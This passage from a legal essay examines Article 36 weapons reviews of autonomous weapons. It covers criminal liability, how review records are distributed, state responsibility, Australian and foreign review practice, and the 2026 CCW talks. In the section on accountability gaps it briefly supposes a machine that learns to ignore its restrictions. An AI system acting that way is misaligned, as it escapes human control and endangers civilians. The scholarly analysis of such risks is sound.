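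A prosecutor has a more promising case when the weapon was used outside those conditions. Bo and colleagues cite Massingham and McKenzie's chapter among the works suggesting that reviews can help prove the mental element. The review's recommendations can go into the weapon's manual, and using the weapon in other circumstances can then be evidence of intent or knowledge. This is the best use of the idea, but it depends on the manual's wording. If the only instruction is "not for use at night", an officer who used the weapon at night certainly knew of the ban, but may have thought it was there to protect the sensors. The case against the officer is much stronger if the manual includes a warning that the weapon cannot recognise civilians in the dark. Reviewers who want their conditions to count in court should therefore give the reasons for them.

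A careless review can also protect the user. Bo and colleagues argue that users may assume that the people who developed and tested a weapon acted in good faith, since no one can personally check everything. If the reviewers missed an obvious fault, a user who relied on them has a good defence. The reviewers may also have a defence, because under Article 25 of the Statute a person who assists a crime must do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and careless reviewers don't have that purpose.

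Geoffrey Corn has proposed making the officials who buy and field autonomous weapons criminally responsible for "objectively foreseeable failures" of the review process. McDougall answers that nobody would be liable under this rule if the review was careful and the weapon still did something unexpected. That is true, but it is not a good reason to exempt careless reviewers from liability.

### Records that nobody reads

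A review cannot show what an operator knew if the operator never saw it. Massingham and McKenzie do not think everyone who deploys a weapon needs all the technical detail. They say how much each level of the hierarchy should receive depends on the type of weapon, the risk and the intended use. But they want the armed forces to document how the information is distributed and to make that record available to investigators.

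This is the most practical part of their proposal. If headquarters received the 2% figure but the operator's manual described the weapon only as "reliable in daylight", investigators could use the distribution record to help clear the operator and identify whoever wrote or approved the manual. Without it, they might spend months questioning the operator, who knew least.

Prosecutors may have trouble obtaining review records. States often keep reviews secret, and Bo and colleagues note that states have no duty to share details of how they investigate possible violations and rarely do so. In many cases the prosecutor would be requesting documents from the armed forces in which the accused served. Corn asks whether resistance to requests for evidence about an attack decision should ever count against the accused. For review records that would usually be unfair, because a drone operator does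 not control the defence ministry's archive, which may also hold the document that would have acquitted the operator.

Users may also prefer to stay ignorant, and Jonathan Kwik argues in *I Plead Ignorance* (*International Law Studies*, 2026) that modern AI gives them more opportunities to do so because its behaviour is unpredictable and often counterintuitive. He models how a user's state of mind changes after news that an earlier incident killed civilians, depending on whether the user investigates the cause. A user who investigates may learn something that makes the next attack a crime, while one who does not can still plead ignorance. Criminal law therefore rewards commanders for neglecting the monitoring and post-battle analysis that their duties of precaution and constant care require.

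Kwik's argument is a serious problem for Massingham and McKenzie. If receiving a review can help to convict an officer, a cautious officer has a reason to avoid it. An army could partly address this by delivering the findings to everyone who needs them and requiring a signature, so that the record would show any refusal to read them. Signed delivery would not help with facts that emerge only if somebody investigates the previous attack. In those cases, military discipline may work better than a war crimes trial, because the army can punish an officer for failing to investigate without proving that the officer intended anyone's death.

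### When nobody is guilty

Even perfect records would leave some deaths for which no one is criminally responsible. McDougall imagines a future weapon that has passed its Article 36 review and extensive testing. Nobody misuses it, but it behaves in a way nobody predicted and kills civilians before anyone can stop it. Some writers argue that someone would still be to blame. Charles Dunlap, for example, says that deploying a weapon that is expected to attack unforeseeably is itself a punishable breach. McDougall is not persuaded, because no test covers everything and, in her view, the law does not demand a 100% success rate, so a commander could lawfully deploy a weapon that later does something unforeseen. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes are inevitable.

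Campaigners often treat this "accountability gap" as a reason to ban or restrict autonomous weapons. McDougall, who has represented Australia in negotiations on amending the Statute, thinks they have the order wrong, and that states should first decide whether to prohibit the conduct and only then whether to make it a crime. If states want someone to be guilty whenever an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills a civilian, they can amend the criminal law. She also says the campaigners' logic would require a ban on human soldiers, since soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a war crime.

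The comparison with soldiers works for honest mistakes, but less well for a machine that learns to ignore its restrictions, because a soldier who decides to ignore the rules and shoots civilians can at least be put on trial. McDougall is more convincing when she says that the central question is a policy one about how much risk to civilians states will tolerate from weapons that have passed every reasonable test.

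States can also be responsible. Massingham and McKenzie play this down in their summary when they write that IHL and international criminal law focus on "the conduct of humans, not the conduct of States". That is right about criminal trials and a useful reminder that machines do not have legal duties, but it is wrong about IHL. Article 36 is addressed to states, and so is Common Article 1, on which Massingham built her thesis. The Rome Statute also provides that its rules on individuals do not affect the responsibility of states.

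Massingham gives state responsibility more weight in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, a later article with Dale Stephens (2022). Its summary cites Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Massingham and Stephens nevertheless find it unclear how this would work for an autonomous weapon, partly because some descriptions make it sound as if the weapon, and not its user, breaks the law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues instead that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility. She has the stronger case on whose act it was, because a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon is a member of the armed forces and the launch is that soldier's act.

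It is harder to say whether the state has broken a rule. State responsibility does not generally depend on proof of intent, but a reasonable mistake about a target may not violate IHL at all. Bo and colleagues treat the status of unintended harm as unsettled, but they say that failing to review a new weapon, or reviewing it inadequately, is itself a breach for which the state is responsible. A missing review would usually help the accused at a criminal trial, because the prosecutor would have less evidence of what the accused knew, but it would help to prove a claim against a state that had a duty to carry out the review.

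Victims may still struggle to get anything from the state. Massingham and Stephens see some movement towards reparations but note that people seeking compensation for the acts of armed forces have faced several obstacles. They suggest adding some kind of collective or "team" responsibility to the existing rules, so that states can address errors without blaming one person. They do not say who would belong to the team or what it would owe the victims.

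## How Australia and other states carry out reviews

Australia joined Additional Protocol I in 1991, but its armed forces had no formal procedure for weapons reviews until June 2005, when the Department of Defence issued an instruction on them. The instruction, which Massingham describes in her thesis, makes the Director-General of the Australian Defence Force (ADF) Legal Service responsible for reviewing every new weapon that the ADF proposes to study, develop, acquire, adopt or modify. The Director-General must determine whether the weapon and its intended use in combat are consistent with Australia's treaties and with customary law.

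Australia's 2005 instruction follows Article 36 closely, but it adds modified weapons, which the article does not mention, and leaves out "means" and "methods" of warfare. The omission could matter for AI. Buchan classes Lavender, the Israeli software that marked people as potential targets, as a means of warfare. If he is right, Article 36 would require Australia to review similar software, but the instruction might not.

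A form attached to the instruction includes questions about what the weapon is for, what it should do to people and equipment, why the ADF wants it and what injuries its normal use is likely to cause. It also covers whether other weapons could do the same job, which other armed forces have or are considering the weapon, and whether anyone has already evaluated it. These questions are useful for reviewing a new bullet, for example, because a reviewer has reason to suspect unnecessary suffering if another bullet would stop a soldier just as well with less severe wounds. But none of the questions Massingham lists concerns training data, predictability or self-learning, which she and McKenzie later wanted in the review of an autonomous weapon.

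By 2016 the ADF's reviews went beyond its own form. Colonel P. A. Cumming told Massingham by email that the instruction "no longer accurately reflects how weapons reviews are conducted" and that the actual process had become more comprehensive. The directorate responsible was revising the instruction and considering whether to involve lawyers earlier in a weapon's development, use technical experts more, do more about means and methods, and improve access to its database of past reviews.

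Massingham concludes that Australia has "one of the more robust systems" of review in the world. This is weaker praise than it sounds, because she also reports that only a handful of states had any formal system.

### Committees and legal officers

Massingham quotes two minimum requirements set by Lawand. A state needs a permanent procedure that starts automatically whenever the state develops or acquires a weapon, and a law or order that makes the procedure compulsory. Beyond that, states can organise reviews as they like. The thesis describes four other systems, relying partly on a 2002 study, so some details may have changed.

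Sweden and the United States both began formal reviews in 1974, prompted by the Vietnam War. In Sweden, a delegation of legal, military, medical and technical specialists conducts the reviews, meeting three or four times a year and deciding by consensus. In the United States, the Judge Advocate General of the military department acquiring the weapon reviews it, consulting doctors, engineers and environmental experts and sometimes asking for more tests. In Norway, a committee chaired by the Defence Command's legal office has reviewed all the armed forces' weapons since 1999. A British minister told parliament in 2013 that all weapons and equipment entering service since 1999 had gone through a formal review.

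The Swedish and American systems differ most in who can stop a weapon. If the Swedish delegation works by consensus, a doctor or an engineer can hold up a weapon that the lawyers would approve. In the American system, experts advise a lawyer, who makes the decision. The Swedish arrangement is attractive for a weapon that runs on a neural network, because the most serious doubts may be technical ones that a lawyer would not think to raise.

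Sweden's delegation is much less suitable for urgent software updates. It meets three or four times a year, so it could not approve a change to target recognition within hours of the enemy putting tyres on its tanks. A single legal officer could, although US Army officers complain that their own process is too slow for this. Sweden could keep the delegation for the original review and let it delegate small updates, but someone would still have to decide which updates count as small.

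The British minister pointed out that the duty is not retrospective, so the armed forces still had older weapons that had never gone through an Article 36 review. Two military lawyers whom Massingham cites, Duncan Blake and Joseph Imburgia, say that such weapons are presumed lawful unless evidence shows otherwise. That is reasonable for an old missile that still works as it always has. But if engineers give the missile software that chooses its own targets, its long record of lawful use is weak evidence that the new version is lawful. Australia's instruction deals with this case fairly well, because it covers any weapon that the ADF modified after 1 June 2005.

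### Testing an aircraft at home

In *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list* (2021), Massingham points out that reviewers depend on test results, which the armed forces must obtain without breaking their own country's law. Rules on workplace safety, civil aviation, the environment, noise and privacy can all limit where and how the ADF tests an autonomous system or trains people to use it. She wants designers to take account of these rules from the start. Most of them would apply equally to an unarmed surveillance aircraft and a weapon.

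Massingham's main example in 2021 was aviation. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Regulations required a qualified remote pilot to control every uncrewed aircraft and to be able to intervene at "all stages of the flight". She says this barred the Australian Defence Force from deploying autonomous aircraft.

The rule did not necessarily prevent all useful tests. Testers could in principle watch how the software behaves while a pilot who is able to intervene chooses not to. It would be harder to test what the aircraft does after losing radio contact, since the pilot must always be able to intervene. This gap is important because an enemy will try to jam the radio, and an aircraft that can carry on alone is most useful and most dangerous when that happens.

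Boeing's Loyal Wingman aircraft, now called the Ghost Bat, made its first test flight in March 2021 at Woomera, a remote range in South Australia. The flight was pre-programmed and had human oversight, but Boeing was designing the aircraft to complete flights without real-time oversight. It could also carry weapons. Massingham wrote in *Boeing to build AI military aircraft in Australia* (2021) that the ADF would need new aviation rules before it could fly the aircraft over Australia without real-time oversight. The authorities would also have to decide whether to allow weapons on it. Flights outside remote ranges would raise further concerns, such as sensors accidentally collecting personal data or a crash starting a bushfire.

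The legal change would be easy because the regulations are updated every six months, but Massingham thought the government should consider the wider consequences first.

Massingham uses Germany's Euro Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, as a warning. Germany spent nearly US$800 million on it but cancelled it before it entered service, and the aircraft went to a military museum at Berlin-Gatow. Among other problems, it had no "sense and avoid" system to prevent collisions, so it could not get clearance to fly in European airspace.

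The Euro Hawk shows how expensive it can be to neglect domestic and civil aviation law, but it does not show a failure of weapons review, because an aircraft can comply fully with IHL and still be unsafe to fly near airliners. The case is indirectly relevant to reviewers. If the air force cannot fly a system regularly at home, it will have less evidence of how the system behaves and fewer operators who know its limits.

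Australian reviewers are likely to need plenty of such evidence. In its 2023–24 annual report, Defence said it was "accelerating near-term investments" in uncrewed aerial systems, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. The campaign group SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025) says that Australian companies are helping to develop autonomous loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target, as well as land vehicles and targeting software.

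### Did Australia "ignore" Common Article 1?

In her thesis chapter on new technologies, Massingham calls Australia's approach to weapons reviews under Article 36 "relatively robust". She criticises the government for not using Common Article 1, the promise to respect and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions, as a guide when it made policy. She means this when she writes in the abstract that Australia "ignored" Common Article 1 in its approach to new weapons technologies.

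The Australian Defence Force (ADF) told Massingham that its doctrine did not mention Common Article 1 as a specific obligation. It said it nevertheless complied with the article, including by following Article 36, and that the duty to "ensure respect" extended to the whole government. Australia had published no specific policy on autonomous weapons. At a UN meeting of experts in 2014, it fully supported Article 36 reviews and said that these weapons, "if they are to be used", should be used only in accordance with existing international law. It made no official statement and submitted no paper at the 2015 meeting.

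Massingham's word "ignored" is too strong. A government can keep a promise without citing it, and she herself describes this promise as a matter of good faith and due diligence, which a state shows through its actions. She also uses "ignored" for the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons exports, though she credits Australia with a leading role in bringing it about.

Massingham's argument is more persuasive as a plea for consistency. She accuses Australia of undermining Common Article 1 on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, largely out of deference to the United States. If officials had to ask of every weapon what Australia could reasonably do to make others obey the law, they would at least have to explain why they pursued that goal energetically on arms exports but obstructed it on cluster munitions. For new technologies, she recommends that Australia promote both Article 36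 and the view that existing IHL applies to them.

### The meetings in Sydney

Australia has since done much of what she recommended. The ADF's Directorate of Operations and International Law convened an expert meeting on the review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in April 2024, after one there in March 2023. Colonel Damian Copeland chaired the 2024 meeting, and government and outside experts came from eight states, including Australia, New Zealand and Norway. barnoldlaw (2024) quotes the meeting's report in *Weapons*.

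This was roughly the kind of advocacy Massingham had in mind, though Australian officials may not have been thinking of Common Article 1. But the meetings were not her work. Her university fellowship had ended by then, and the University of Queensland's *Research Papers* lists other authors for both reports, including Netta Goussac, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders.

States could compare their own procedures with the first meeting's list of possible good practices, and the second meeting continued that work. The format suits a subject governments are secretive about, because officials can explain how a review works without revealing the findings on a particular weapon. Lawyers and engineers can also learn which questions the other profession considers badly framed.

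The small number of participants limits what the meetings could achieve. Most parties to Additional Protocol I are not known to conduct reviews, and a meeting of eight states cannot have reached many of them. Participation is also voluntary, and a list of good practices is not legally binding.

Many of the same people are also involved at every stage. Copeland chaired the 2024 meeting, and Goussac, Liivoja and Sanders helped to write both reports. All four are co-writing the planned *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. They know the subject very well, but agreement among them is weak evidence that governments agree.

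### What the United Nations talks decided in 2026

Governments have been able to state their points of agreement in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

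The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in words that largely repeat Article 36. States should also ensure a review of any modification that significantly affects a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

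The first provision is weaker than the duty that parties to Additional Protocol I already have. The draft avoids undercutting that duty by adding that states should do these things "in addition to their legal obligations". Participants at a January 2026 meeting still objected to presenting reviews as recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The second provision is more useful because it specifies which changes matter. It would clearly apply to the update for tanks covered in tyres, whereas it is debatable whether the US Army's rule would.

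States defended both provisions at the group's final session. According to United Nations transcripts, Mexico called legal reviews necessary for working out in advance the conditions under which a weapon would comply with the law, and Peru wanted to keep the text on reviews, including reviews of modified systems. The wording on reviews seems to have become firmer by the end, since Türkiye explained in its closing remarks, also transcribed by the United Nations, how it understood a "must" in that paragraph. However, the text's drafters have expressly left its legal nature open, so even a "must" creates no new legal duty.

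The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" when he presented it a few days later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise found that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

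The report's description of an autonomous weapon could also affect what reviewers have to examine. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components, while the final version requires only that the parts be "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is much looser, although the chair had told delegations that it meant the same as the old. In a network, one sensor may detect a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, with the combination changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could make a component part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute, and states might then have to review it under Article 36.

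Sari is right that the wording is loose, but it probably does not expand the duty to review by itself. The experts were describing autonomous weapons for the CCW, and they cannot redefine "weapon" or "means" in another treaty. His example of a changing network is a problem for reviewers under any definition. If they test a missile with one radar and it later receives targets from another, the test results may no longer apply. They should probably approve particular combinations of missile and sensor, or set a minimum quality for any sensor that feeds the missile.

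The group sent its elements to a review conference of the CCW's 128 parties in November 2026 and recommended that the conference endorse them. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference reached only a minimal consensus and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The talks have therefore not produced a binding duty to review autonomous weapons or any outside body to check the reviews. States still have the same duties as before, under Article 36 or, more arguably, under custom and Common Article 1.

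### Judging one's own weapons in secret

That result leaves much to national reviews, which suits some governments. Australia still insisted in 2024 that autonomous weapons required no new international law, according to Declassified Australia's *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (2024). It preferred to build a shared understanding of how existing IHL applies. It has also pointed to its "system of control", the arrangements it relies on to comply with its legal obligations. Russia went further at the meeting where in den Bosch presented the report, seeing no convincing case for new restrictions and wanting each state to choose its own forms of human control.

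There are good reasons to rely on national reviews. They apply to weapons that no treaty has anticipated, and a state can begin one immediately, whereas CCW parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. A reviewer inside the defence ministry can see classified test results that a foreign inspector would not. States outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, can also conduct reviews.

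One objection to these reviews is that a government judges in secret whether it may have a weapon it wants, and nobody can make it judge honestly. Two armies could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without the public in either country finding out. Massingham reported that states had no interest in an independent system of review.

Massingham thought it highly unlikely that the Department of Defence would release its reviews of new technologies. She notes that much information about the government's approach was not public and that officials could not give it to her for national security reasons. Her favourable assessment of Australia's system therefore rests on the written procedure and on what the ADF told her about it. Her assessment may well be correct, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers ever rejected a weapon that senior officers strongly wanted.

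A treaty banning certain autonomous weapons would give reviewers a clearer rule to apply, though national reviews would still be needed. It would also make bad reviews easier to spot, because other states could see that a government was fielding a type of weapon it had promised not to have. States can have both reviews and new law, although some governments present reviews as an alternative.

States could also reveal more about their reviews without publishing secrets. In Australia, parliament is the natural place to start. The Australian Human Rights Commission made a submission about lethal autonomous weapons to the parliamentary committee on defence, *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024). A subcommittee has also examined the policies Defence needs for such weapons, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons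 related issues*. Members of parliament could ask for the current review instruction, the number of reviews each year, and how many ended in rejection or conditions on use. They could also ask which software changes trigger a new review.

If Defence reported no rejections in ten years, the reviewers might be approving everything, or lawyers might be persuading engineers to fix illegal designs before the formal review. The number of approvals with conditions would help distinguish these explanations, since a reviewer who never places restrictions on autonomous weapons is probably not reviewing them carefully.
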